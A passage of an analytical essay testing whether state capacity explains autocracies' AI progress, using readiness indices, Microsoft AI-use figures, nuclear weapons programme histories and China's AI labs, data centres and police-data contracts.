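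All seven predictors correspond to components of the Oxford index in those years, as described in *Government AI Readiness Index 2023* (Hankins, Fuentes Nettel et al., 2023). If the study measures readiness by the Oxford score, it is using parts of the score to explain the whole. The index averaged three pillars equally. The government pillar had four components, each worth one-twelfth of the total, while the other two pillars had three components each, worth one-ninth apiece. The four "strongest" predictors all come from the pillars with heavier components, and the other three all come from the government pillar. The ranking of causes could therefore result from how Oxford Insights weights the components.

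The World Bank's *AI readiness is a policy choice* has a subtler version of this problem. It predicts each country's IMF score from its economic complexity, meaning the variety and sophistication of its exports and research, and finds 24 countries that score well above the prediction. Four of them are among the ten autocracies compared earlier: Singapore, China, Kazakhstan and Vietnam. No Gulf state is on the list, and neither is the United States, whose score is about what its economic complexity predicts.

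These 24 countries stood out most on regulation and ethics, at every level of income. The World Bank's economist takes this as evidence that governments can choose to be ready, and points to the dedicated AI offices in Rwanda and Ghana. But the IMF's regulation dimension consists of a survey question on whether the law adapts well to digital business, plus ratings of government effectiveness and voice and accountability, so it doesn't count offices or laws. It relies mainly on perceptions and ignores existing regulations, according to a presentation published by the IMF. The study's finding that countries with better-rated governments score higher on the index is therefore partly circular, because the index includes ratings of government.

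China's place on the list fits Dolan's finding that the Chinese state is unusually capable for the country's income. However, Dolan's index also uses ratings of government effectiveness, so the list doesn't independently confirm the finding.

Summaries of such results can omit their caveats. The index awards points for clear strategies and accountability structures. CADE's *Oxford's Government AI Readiness Index 2025 released* cites the tendency of high-scoring countries to have them as support for its first lesson, that governance matters more than technology alone.

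### Models, chips and users

An outcome measure that leaves out government quality avoids this problem. Three candidates are the number of advanced models a country has produced, its share of the world's AI chips, and the share of its people who use AI.

Among cross-national statistics, model counts come closest to measuring a country's ability to build advanced AI. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from Europe. "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier", so it can include models such as the UAE's Falcon. Of the ten autocracies, only China has any frontier models.

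Figures for compute are less reliable. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in Epoch's dataset of AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. But the dataset covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world total, and Chinese companies have reasons to hide what they own. Location is also a poor guide to control because many data centres have foreign operators. Oxford's infrastructure pillar, which also counts data and connectivity, is a rough substitute. China scores 78, Singapore and the UAE 74 each, Saudi Arabia 63 and the other six between 45 and 58.

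Use of AI is the only one of the three with a meaningful figure for all ten. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each of 147 economies who used a generative AI product in a given period. The measure was developed at Microsoft and uses anonymised records of activity on the company's products, adjusted for the devices people own and how many people are online.

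Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) ranks the UAE first in the world for AI adoption at 70.1% and Singapore second at 63.4%, compared with a world average of 17.8%. The Thai news site RYT9 (2026) reported Microsoft's figures for the next quarter as 73.3% for the UAE, 64.3% for Singapore and 18.8% for the world. The UAE's lead over Singapore widened between the two quarters, and *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption* (Jassem, 2026) also reported a widening gap.

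Building AI and using it are different abilities. The United States leads the world in frontier models but ranked 21st in AI use, at 31.3%. China's rate of use, 16.4%, was below the world average.

Some of these numbers are unreliable. The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) reports that they rest mainly on data from Windows computers and Microsoft products such as Bing and Copilot, and that consolidated data was lacking for Russia, Iran and China. The Chinese figure looks especially doubtful. It rose by only 0.1 points in early 2026, while Vietnam's rose by 3 points and South Korea's by 6.4. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had 89% of the Chinese market, so Microsoft can't directly observe most use there.

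Low AI use in some autocracies may reflect limited access to AI services more than weak administration. DeepSeek had 56% of the market in Belarus and 43% in Russia, which Microsoft attributes to restrictions on American services. Use is also growing quickly from this low base. It rose by 31% in Iran, 28% in Belarus and about 25% in Kazakhstan, Vietnam and Russia between the first half of 2025 and early 2026.

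Twelve West African countries, including Nigeria and Mauritania, have identical figures in all three periods. Microsoft has presumably applied a regional estimate where it lacks local data, so a regression on the full dataset would have fewer independent cases than countries.

The measure also leaves out the state's own use of AI, since it counts people, such as students and office workers, who use a chatbot. Microsoft attributes the UAE's lead to government action, including the appointment of a minister for AI in 2017 and years of using AI in public services. That may well be right, but Microsoft is not a neutral judge, because it is a large investor in the Emirati company G42. Wealth is a simpler explanation. Misra and colleagues found a strong correlation between use and GDP, and Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that countries fall much further behind once GDP per person drops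 below $20,000.

### A worked example with ten autocracies

The following calculation checks whether autocracies with more capable states also have more AI users. It illustrates the method and its limits but does not test the argument.

Spearman's rank correlation compares two orderings of the same countries. It is 1 if the orderings match, −1 if one reverses the other and around 0 if they are unrelated. Where there are no ties,

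$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of countries and $d_i$ is the difference between country $i$'s two ranks. The table uses the order of the ten countries on the Hanson-Sigman index for 2010 and Microsoft's figures for early 2026. The GDP ranks use approximate values for 2024 at market exchange rates.

| Country | Capacity rank | AI use | Use rank | Squared difference | Total GDP rank | GDP per person rank |
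|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1 | 63.4% | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Qatar | 2 | 41.8% | 3 | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| UAE | 3 | 70.1% | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Belarus | 4 | 9.6% | 9 | 25 | 10 | 8 |
| Russia | 5 | 9.5% | 10 | 25 | 2 | 5 |
| Kazakhstan | 6 | 15.9% | 7 | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| China | 7 | 16.4% | 6 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Vietnam | 8 | 26.5% | 5 | 9 | 6 | 10 |
| Iran | 9 | 12.6% | 8 | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| Saudi Arabia | 10 | 29.4% | 4 | 36 | 3 | 4 |

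The squared differences add up to 104, so $\rho = 1 - 624/990$, or about 0.37. Leaving out China and reranking the other nine gives 0.43. With total GDP as the predictor, the correlation falls to 0.09. Singapore and the UAE have almost the same GDP, as do Vietnam and Iran, but swapping the ranks within either pair leaves the correlation close to zero. A large economy evidently doesn't make a population more likely to use AI.

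Wealth per person does much better, with a correlation of 0.64. Richer autocracies also tend to have higher capacity, so the next step is to ask how much of the link between capacity and use remains once wealth is taken into account. The partial correlation answers this:

$$\rho_{CU \cdot W} = \frac{\rho_{CU} - \rho_{CW}\,\rho_{UW}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{CW}^2)(1-\rho_{UW}^2)}}$$

Here $C$ is capacity, $U$ is use and $W$ is wealth per person. Capacity and wealth correlate at 0.66 among the ten, which gives a partial correlation of −0.09 between capacity and use, controlling for wealth. On these figures, capacity adds almost nothing to wealth as a predictor of use.

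An analyst could report that state capacity strongly predicts AI use or that it makes no difference, depending on which respectable index they chose. The earlier comparison had World Bank government effectiveness scores for eight of the ten countries, all but Kazakhstan and Vietnam. Among these eight, AI use has a correlation of 0.88 with the World Bank scores, 0.50 with the Hanson-Sigman index and 0.76 with wealth per person. After adjusting for wealth, the correlation with the World Bank scores is still 0.68.

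The World Bank's scores may give a higher correlation because most of them are more recent, because they treat the Gulf states' low taxes more fairly, or because the raters already knew about Emirati and Singaporean AI. Choosing the measure with the higher correlation would be a mistake without a way to tell these explanations apart.

The headline correlation of 0.37 could be due to chance. If the two rankings were unrelated, a sample of ten countries would still show a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about three times in ten. The plausible range for the true correlation is about −0.3 to 0.8. The ten countries are also not a random sample of the world's 92 autocracies, since they include the best-known and most technologically active ones.

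More countries would help, because reliably detecting a correlation of 0.37 takes about 55 cases. A study of all autocracies with good data could settle whether state capacity matters for AI use in them. It would need recent capacity scores and would have to adjust for wealth and for restrictions on American services.

No such remedy exists for building frontier models. China scores one and the other nine countries score zero. The correlation with Hanson-Sigman capacity is −0.17, because China ranks only seventh in capacity. The correlation with total GDP is 0.52, the highest value possible when only one country out of ten has succeeded. Without China, no correlation can be calculated, because the remaining countries all have the same score. The higher correlation for GDP is weak evidence that it is the better predictor, because any irrelevant trait would have a one-in-ten chance of putting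 China first, and China also ranks first of the ten in population and electricity generation.

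## Bureaucratic capacity and the lesson of nuclear weapons programmes

Only one autocracy is near the frontier of AI, so evidence on what a bureaucracy contributes has to come from an older technology, and nuclear weapons are the best documented. Seventeen states have made a determined attempt to build a bomb, at least ten of them under autocratic rule, and researchers have read many of the programmes' files and interviewed many of their scientists.

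### What a capable bureaucracy does for a technical project

To build something difficult, a state has to choose people, let them work, check their progress and change the plan when it is failing. Bureaucratic capacity helps with all of this. Officials who appoint on merit get people who can do the work and judge whether others have done it. Rules that limit politicians' power over experts let the experts base technical decisions, such as how to enrich uranium, on physics and what the country's factories can make, rather than on which method a minister prefers.

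Engineers also report more honestly when their careers are secure, because someone who could lose his job or his life over a failed experiment has a strong reason to keep quiet about it. An administration that keeps proper records of its budgets, schedules and test results can compare progress with the plan and abandon a bad method after two years instead of ten.

Experts need protection from interference by rulers, but rulers also need protection from experts who are wrong. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, the political scientist Jacques Hymans describes how Juan Perón, Argentina's president, gave an Austrian physicist named Ronald Richter his complete trust and a secret island laboratory where nobody interfered with him. Richter had no peer-reviewed publications to justify this confidence, and nobody competent checked his work. He later announced that he had achieved controlled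 nuclear fusion, but he had misread his experiment.

### Why programmes slowed down after 1970

*Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (Hymans 2012) shows that later nuclear weapons programmes were slower and failed more often, even though the science of the bomb has become much easier to obtain since the 1940s. All seven programmes that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded when Hymans wrote, at least half had definitively failed, and Iran's was unresolved. The three later successes took about 17 years on average, ranging from 5 years for South Africa to 18 for Pakistan and 29 for North Korea.

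Chance is an unlikely explanation for the falling success rate. Leaving out Iran, ten of the other 16 programmes succeeded. If starting dates made no difference, the probability that all seven early programmes would be among those ten is

$$\frac{\binom{10}{7}}{\binom{16}{7}} = \frac{120}{11{,}440} \approx 0.01$$

Something other than luck must therefore separate the early programmes from the later ones, and Hymans thinks it was the kind of state. He borrows two terms from the sociologist Max Weber. In a legal-rational state, rules and norms deter politicians from interfering in technical work. In a neo-patrimonial state, a "big man" rules through personal favour and few institutions constrain him. Most early programmes were in legal-rational states, and most later ones were in neo-patrimonial states.

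Motivation is central to Hymans's theory. He argues that scientists work well when leaders respect their professional judgment and appeal to their national pride, and badly when leaders try to command them. A neo-patrimonial ruler interferes because nothing stops him. He tends to interfere more when he wants the bomb more, so his enthusiasm can delay it.

Hymans also compared the programmes' efficiency with an index of government capacity. He first published the correlation as 0.77, then corrected it to −0.57 in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), a published debate about his book. The sign is presumably negative because more capable states took fewer years. Squaring the correlation suggests that capacity accounts for about a third of the variation. Hymans calls the index very crude and puts little weight on it. The United States built its bomb faster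 than any other country but scored below Britain, France, South Africa and Israel on the index.

Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the reviewers in the debate, lists ten states that sought nuclear weapons and scored low on the index. The next table sorts all 17 programmes by whether the state is on his list and by starting date, and counts Iran's as unsuccessful.

| | Began before 1970 | Began in 1970 or later |
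|---|---|---|
| On the list of low scorers | 2 of 2 succeeded | 2 of 8 succeeded |
| Not on the list | 5 of 5 succeeded | 1 of 2 succeeded |

Four of the ten low scorers built a bomb, against six of the other seven. This gap is only weak support for Hymans's theory, because it mostly disappears within each period. Every early programme succeeded whatever its score, and only two of the later states did not score low, against eight that did. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of weak bureaucracy from that of everything else that changed around 1970. Speed supports the theory a little better. Four of the five early states that did not score low took three to six years, while China and India took nine and ten.

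### Iraq and Libya

The evidence for the theory therefore comes mainly from the histories of particular programmes. Saddam Hussein's Iraq spent about a billion dollars on nuclear weapons during the 1980s. By the 1991 Gulf War it had produced tiny quantities of enriched uranium and none of the highly enriched uranium needed for a bomb.

Hymans blames distrustful and domineering leadership, which became much worse when Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took over the programme in 1987. In *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, a review of the book, Hibbs (2013) summarises how Kamel then abruptly replaced electromagnetic enrichment with gas centrifuges, exposed the programme to foreign scrutiny by buying equipment on the black market, and intimidated scientists with unrealistic deadlines.

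The timing does not fit this account well. Gaurav Kampani, another reviewer in the roundtable, points out that Saddam left his scientists largely alone between 1981 and 1987, yet they made little progress. He puts much of the blame on the chief scientist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, who insisted on his own variant of the enrichment process over a proven one and stopped his teams from sharing information. On this view, the programme had gone wrong before the meddling started.

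Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who used archives and interviews for her book *Unclear Physics* (2016), also rejects the idea that Saddam micromanaged the programme. Her article for War on the Rocks, *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, describes a ruler who could not find out what was happening. In 1985 his leading scientists promised a major breakthrough by 1990 without specifying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline, but nobody was willing to tell Saddam. When they could no longer hide the delays, they blamed another agency, which Kamel ran, and Saddam responded by putting Kamel in charge of the whole programme.

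Braut-Hegghammer's version fits the chronology better, and it makes independent oversight the most important part of the mechanism. Saddam suspected that his scientists were hiding things but lacked the institutions to audit them, as she explains in *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (Good Authority, 2016). Iraq's scientists had a fair amount of freedom for six years, but there were no competent outsiders who could examine their work and report on it truthfully.

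Libya did worse than Iraq at almost everything. Saddam had split the Iraqi state into competing agencies, whereas Muammar Gaddafi dismantled most of Libya's institutions during the 1970s. According to War on the Rocks, Libyan scientists often failed to turn up for work, and the regime could not simply sack them because it had so few. Staff left expensive equipment unopened because they feared the unsteady electricity supply would break it. Sand clogged the cooling pipes of a Soviet-built research reactor. A decade of work on centrifuges in the 1980s produced nothing.

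Gaddafi then tried to buy his way past these problems. Libya bought a complete kit for an industrial enrichment plant, along with a bomb design, from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Hymans recounts that after Gaddafi gave up the programme in 2003, inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates. This is strong evidence that money cannot replace capacity when a state has to assemble and run the technology itself.

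The two countries make a useful pair because both had personalist rulers, oil money and powerful enemies, and Iraq, which had more of a state left, got further. But Iraq also had roughly four times Libya's population and more scientists. Researchers also disagree about how far Iraq got. Braut-Hegghammer believes it would most likely have had a bomb by the mid-1990s if Saddam hadn't invaded Kuwait, and she thinks Kamel's reorganisation was starting to work. Hymans thinks Iraq was nowhere near success and that its government had probably lost faith in its scientists before the invasion.

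### Mao's China

China tested a nuclear bomb in 1964, nine years after starting its programme and three years ahead of its own target. The country was poor, isolated and ruled by Mao Zedong, who despised bureaucracy. Its success therefore appears to be strong evidence against a theory that links success to orderly institutions.

Hymans gives much of the credit to General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project and chose people for their expertise over their political reliability. Nie described himself as a servant of the experts. His project was a pocket of efficiency, and it finished shortly before Mao launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966, a decade of political upheaval in which officials sent leading scientists to work on farms. China's nuclear submarine project, which was still unfinished, suffered badly.

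Kampani objects that politics intruded more on the bomb project in China than in Iraq, yet China succeeded. He adds that China's submarine-launched missile took nearly two decades even in the calmer years after Mao, so political chaos can't fully explain its delay. Hymans replies that states lie on a spectrum between his two types and can move along it. He describes a struggle between Mao's faction and a more rule-bound one around Liu Shaoqi, China's president. The project advanced when Liu's side was stronger and ran into trouble when Mao's was.

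This reply is plausible history, but it makes the theory harder to test. If researchers may reclassify a state once they know how its project turned out, almost any result will fit. Hymans would need to measure who was winning that struggle without relying on the project's own progress. He also concedes that an exceptional manager can overcome a bad system. This is a serious problem for predictions based on national scores, because no index of state capacity in 1955 would have identified Nie Rongzhen as such a manager.

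The Soviet Union raises a similar problem, because it built its bomb in four years under Stalin, who held more personal power than almost any ruler in modern history. Fuhrmann takes this as evidence that respect for scientists does not always come from a country's wider institutions.

### Wanting a bomb and getting one

Stalin's case is less puzzling if we separate personal power from weak administration. Way and Weeks (2014), in *Making It Personal*, found that personalist regimes are much more likely than others to seek nuclear weapons. By their definition, a personalist leader may still have a well-developed bureaucracy, as Stalin did. They argue that personalist rulers seek the bomb because it deters foreign intervention without strengthening their own generals, whom they also fear, and because nobody at home can veto the expense.

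A 2012 draft of the article gives the details. It covers the years 1946 to 2009 and up to 188 countries, or about 7,900 country-years. The main model is a logistic regression:

$$\ln\frac{p_{it}}{1-p_{it}} = \alpha + \beta P_{it} + \gamma X_{it} + f(s_{it})$$

Here $p_{it}$ is the probability that country $i$ is pursuing nuclear weapons in year $t$, and $P_{it}$ is 1 for a personalist regime and 0 for any other. $X_{it}$ is a set of other traits, such as the number of neighbouring states, and $s_{it}$ is the number of years the country has gone without pursuing nuclear weapons. The odds of pursuit are $p/(1-p)$, and personalist rule multiplies them by $e^{\beta}$. In the model that excludes very small economies, $\beta$ is 1.60, so the odds are about five times as high. With a different set of dates for the programmes, the odds are about six times as high.

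Counting country-years exaggerates the effect of wanting a bomb, because a regime that tries and fails to build one for 33 years, as Libya did, counts 33 times. Way and Weeks also estimated how likely a regime was to start a programme in a given year, and found that personalist regimes were about 2.5 times as likely as other regimes. This estimate is less certain because it is based on only 17 programme starts.

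Their finding complicates Hymans's success rates. If personalist rulers are unusually keen to try, the attempts will include hopeless projects that a more cautious government would never have approved. Some of the failures may therefore reflect who chose to try more than how well capable states perform. Most governments now announce ambitions for AI, but those announcements are similarly poor evidence of what they can build.

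### Low priority, foreign pressure and the slow successes

Two of the ten later programmes, Pakistan's and North Korea's, are awkward for Hymans because they succeeded in states he regards as neo-patrimonial. He answers that such states usually take longer and fail more often, which is compatible with some of them succeeding. The length of North Korea's programme depends on whether its first test, in 2006, counts as a success. Hymans considers it a failure and counts to 2009, while Way and Weeks treat 2006 as the year North Korea acquired the bomb. On either date, a very poor state with weak institutions acquired the bomb by persisting for a quarter of a century.

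Hymans has good replies to several rival explanations. Poverty does not explain the failures, because the unsuccessful states were richer on average at the start than the successful ones. Inexperience does not explain them either, since most later programmes began in countries that already had a research reactor. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, is a more obvious explanation, but its inspections were weak until the early 1990s. Inspectors and Western intelligence services missed Iraq's huge programme until after the Gulf War.

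Foreign force is harder to dismiss as an explanation for failed programmes. Iraq's programme ended with a lost war and intrusive inspections. Syria's apparently ended after Israel bombed a suspected reactor in 2007, and Gaddafi gave up Libya's as part of a reconciliation with the United States and Britain. Foreign pressure and bad management may also have worked together, because a slow programme gives outsiders more time to stop it. If outsiders had a 5% chance of stopping a programme each year, a seven-year programme would have about a 70% chance of escaping ($0.95^7$), and a 17-year programme about a 42% chance ($0.95^{17}$). The 5% is only an illustration, but the calculation shows how delay alone could cause a mediocre programme to fail.

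The other main rival explanation is that the failed programmes had low priority. According to a report of her seminar published by VCDNP (2017), a research centre in Vienna, Braut-Hegghammer thinks the Iraqi and Libyan programmes failed mainly because neither Saddam nor Gaddafi put the bomb first, and she adds state capacity as the crucial variable. Hymans replies that he included only programmes with a clear order from the top, and that Mao's passion for the bomb both helped and harmed China's programme. It is hard to say how much priority matters independently, because a ruler whose scientists produce nothing for years may well turn to something else.

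### How far the comparison holds for AI

Governments ran all 17 bomb programmes, but companies build most frontier AI. A company in a competitive market has its own reasons to hire on merit and drop methods that fail, so it can supply much of what Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer looked for in the state. The government's main contribution may be to leave the company alone. China's AI companies are the obvious test of this. Protection from interference still matters, because an autocrat can replace a firm's managers with loyalists or order it to use a particular supplier, but a government can avoid such interference without a capable bureaucracy.

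Delay does much more harm in AI than in a nuclear weapons programme. A bomb built to a 1964 design could still destroy a city, so China lost little by taking nine years, and even North Korea benefited from its bomb after a long wait. Newer models overtake a frontier model within months. Reviewing work quickly and correcting mistakes should therefore matter more for AI than it did for the bomb, at least for a state that tries to build models itself.

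The supply chain weakens the comparison in two ways. Advanced chips come from a handful of companies, so export controls could hold back even a well-run state. A weak state, meanwhile, can obtain an open-weight model that is ready to run, whereas Libya had to assemble the parts it received. Weak capacity is therefore less of a barrier to using AI than it was to building a bomb, although a data centre still needs steady electricity, working cooling and staff who turn up, none of which Libya's laboratories managed to secure.

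Skilled people can also leave. Hymans describes how Yugoslav leader Josip Broz Tito ordered his scientists in 1974 to build a bomb, but thousands of the country's scientists and engineers had moved to the West. AI researchers have at least as many reasons to move, and even an administration that hires on merit cannot keep them if foreign companies offer better pay and more compute.

AI also has no equivalent of the first nuclear test, which settles whether a programme has worked, so officials can choose whichever benchmark makes their model look best. But outsiders can check a published model much more easily than a half-built bomb, because they can compare it with its rivals in an afternoon. Honest reporting to superiors therefore matters less for public models than it did for nuclear programmes, though it matters as much as ever for secret military and surveillance systems, which outsiders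 cannot test.

The nuclear record applies most directly to what governments still do themselves: running state laboratories, commissioning military systems, and building the power stations and grids that data centres need. These projects use public money and take years, so officials have time to hide bad news. A state that cannot review and correct such work is likely to repeat some of Iraq's mistakes, even if it has excellent AI companies.

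## China and the building of frontier AI

China is the only autocracy near the frontier, so the case for state capacity depends heavily on what its government did to get its companies there. The government may have built the models itself, enabled companies to build them, or merely let companies build them, which a weak state could have done just as easily.

### The gap with the United States

Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. On the tests DeepSeek chose, the lag appeared to be only two months. CAISI belongs to a rival government, but it fixed its list of tests in advance and included two with unpublished questions, which developers cannot easily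 train for.

CAISI's method resembles the one behind the Hanson-Sigman index, but it estimates the ability of models and the difficulty of tasks:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability that model $i$ solves task $j$, $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $\delta_j$ is the task's difficulty. CAISI converts ability into a rating, on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5 had about 12 times the odds of solving a given task ($3^{460/200}$). The two models were nearly level in mathematics, but GPT-5.5 was far ahead on hacking exercises (71% against 32%) and on rewriting software in another programming language (78% against 44%).

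Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites Stanford's estimate of 2.7%, close to the 3% in China Daily. Percentages mean little when a rating scale has no natural zero. DeepSeek V4's rating is 37% below GPT-5.5's, but adding 1,000 points to both ratings would reduce the difference to 20% without changing either model.

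Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, came closer. It ranked third in the world for overall capability that month, according to Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) judged that it had nearly erased the American lead, citing its success in tests of web design code. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the latest frontier models at hacking. Chinese models seem to lag more on long, difficult tasks than on common ones.

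Some of this ability comes from American models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which describe increasingly sophisticated ways to train models on the output of American ones. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai missed its November target for its next flagship model, partly because American companies had become better at blocking this practice.

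tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, therefore separate China's homegrown capabilities, which rest on its own compute, talent and data, from those it derives from the United States. Nobody has measured the two shares well. But a seven-month lag would probably be longer if Chinese developers had no American models to learn from, and neither the Chinese state nor its companies deserve the credit for that part.

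### Universities

The state's clearest contribution is education. The state runs nearly all of China's leading universities, where the founders of the main labs studied. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has two degrees from Zhejiang University. Z.ai grew out of a research group at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of the researchers named on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China.

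China has trained more AI researchers than it has kept. In a sample of researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022, the think tank MacroPolo found that 47% had earned their first degree in China, compared with 18% in the United States. But only 28% worked in China, compared with 42% in the United States. Some researchers trained abroad and then returned, such as Moonshot's founder Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon.

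Recent AI policy can't explain much of this. The education ministry approved the first 35 undergraduate degrees in AI in 2019, so their first students graduated in 2023, the year Liang founded DeepSeek. The researchers who built China's first strong language models mostly came out of older departments of computer science, mathematics and engineering, which the state had funded for decades. A weak state would have struggled to sustain that funding, so the universities are good evidence for the state-capacity argument. But the capacity they show is broad and slow to build, and it has little to do with a ministry's skill at managing AI.

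### Electricity and idle data centres

China generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, more than twice as much as the United States. State companies own the grid and most of the large power stations, and they plan many years ahead. American developers often wait years to connect a data centre to the grid. Abundant power gives Chinese labs room to grow, but it has probably made little difference so far, because advanced chips have been scarcer for them than electricity.

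The government has had less success planning the data centres themselves. In 2022 it designated eight computing hubs under a programme called Eastern Data, Western Computing, which aimed to move data processing from the crowded coast to inland provinces with cheap power. Local governments and companies then built far more capacity than anyone could use. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that they had announced over 500 data centre projects in 2023 and 2024, and cited Chinese media estimates that up to 80% of the new computing capacity was idle. In July 2025 Reuters reported that inland centres were using only 20–30% of their capacity.

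Local officials advance their careers by delivering what Beijing asks for, and inspectors can verify a finished building more easily than customer satisfaction. Many of the investors knew little about AI. Remote data centres also respond too slowly for some services, and those filled with mediocre chips are unsuitable for training frontier models. As a result, China had idle data centres while it was short of useful compute. The Business Times reports that Moonshot still relies heavily on computing power abroad and expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access.

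This counts seriously against the idea that official planning brought China to the frontier. However, the central government did notice the problem. Reuters reported that it was reviewing projects and designing a national network to sell the surplus, and that more than 100 projects had been cancelled in 18 months. Saddam Hussein's government took far longer to learn that its nuclear programme was failing. The episode suggests that the Chinese state is poor at choosing projects at the local level but reasonably good at finding out when they have gone wrong.

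### Who paid for the leading labs

DeepSeek began with money from High-Flyer, a Hangzhou hedge fund that Liang had co-founded and that used computer models to trade Chinese shares. In 2021 High-Flyer spent about a billion yuan (roughly $150 million) on a cluster of around 10,000 Nvidia chips, a year before the United States restricted exports of such chips to China. The fund wanted the cluster for its own research, and no government plan called for it. Liang founded DeepSeek in 2023 using High-Flyer's profits, staff and chips.

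DeepSeek received state money after it had already succeeded. It took its first outside funding in June 2026 (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*), after it had released V4. Liang put in a controlling share himself, and the largest outside backers were Tencent, an internet company, and CATL, a battery maker.

A second round followed in the autumn. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that the investors included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. According to company records cited in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026), the investors hold 17.3% of DeepSeek through a joint vehicle. China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, supplied about 7.7% of the vehicle's money, which gives it an indirect stake of about 1.3%. The Chinese state can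 give a company orders without owning shares, but these figures show that it didn't build DeepSeek by owning it.

Z.ai has had much more state support. In March 2025 alone, funds owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested about 1.8 billion yuan in it. Moonshot's most important early backer was a private company, Alibaba. All three labs now train strong models, so state investment was evidently not necessary, and it did not prevent Z.ai, which received most of it, from succeeding. Three companies are too few to tell whether it helped.

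State money may matter more for the next generation of companies. Chen (2026) reports in *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* that investors linked to the state supplied more than 90% of the capital committed to China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021. The share rose partly because foreign and private investors pulled back, so the state may not be spending more. Even so, a new lab without a rich founder or a large technology company behind it will probably have to ask a government fund for money. Chen notes a risk of overcapacity, which the data centres illustrate.

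### Police data and commercial software

Facial recognition offers the best causal evidence of the Chinese state's influence on AI companies. A firm that wins a contract to analyse a city's street cameras can use the footage, or an algorithm trained on it, to make products for shops and other private customers. But the contract also occupies its engineers, so the firm might make fewer commercial products. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) measures which effect is larger.

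Beraja and colleagues compared firms that had all won police contracts but gained access to different amounts of data. Comparing firms with and without contracts would have been misleading, because the police may choose better firms, and a contract also brings money, reputation and political connections. The researchers called a contract "data-rich" if it came from a prefecture (a unit of local government below the province) with more high-resolution cameras per person than the median, and "data-scarce" otherwise.

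They identified 7,837 facial-recognition firms, matched them to a database of nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, and counted the software that each firm had registered with the government. Their main model is

$$y_{it} = \sum_T \beta_{1T} T_{it} D_i + \sum_T \beta_{2T} T_{it} + \alpha_t + \gamma_i + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $y_{it}$ is the total number of commercial products that firm $i$ has released by half-year $t$. The variables $T_{it}$ indicate how many half-years separate $t$ from the firm's first contract, and $D_i$ is 1 if that contract was data-rich. The coefficients $\beta_{2T}$ measure the output of firms with data-scarce contracts, and the coefficients $\beta_{1T}$ measure the extra output of firms with data-rich ones. The terms $\alpha_t$ and $\gamma_i$ are period and firm fixed effects, like those in the panel study of AI readiness.

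Three years after the contract, firms with data-rich contracts had released about 1.9 more commercial products than firms with data-scarce ones (95% confidence interval about 0.8 to 2.9), an increase of 20% on the level before the contract. They had also made 2.9 more products for government customers, so the police work had not crowded out the commercial work. In the same model, firms with data-scarce contracts also released 5.8 more commercial products than before, so access to more data explains only part of firms' gains.

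Firms with data-rich contracts were already larger and better funded. But the two groups' output had followed similar trends before the contracts, which suggests that these firms were not already pulling ahead. The result also held when Beraja and colleagues left out Beijing and Shanghai, and when they kept only firms whose first contract came from outside their home province, for which political connections should matter less. The measure of output is probably the weakest part of the study. The program that sorted products by type of customer had a median accuracy of 72%, and counting registrations gives a trivial product the same weight as an excellent one.

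The finding partly supports the argument about state capacity, because installing cameras across the country, keeping their footage and contracting with private firms to analyse it takes administrative reach that many autocracies lack. But the study compares places within China, so it can't show that countries with more capable states produce more AI. It also doesn't concern frontier models, which learn mainly from text, computer code and images that companies can gather without help from the police.

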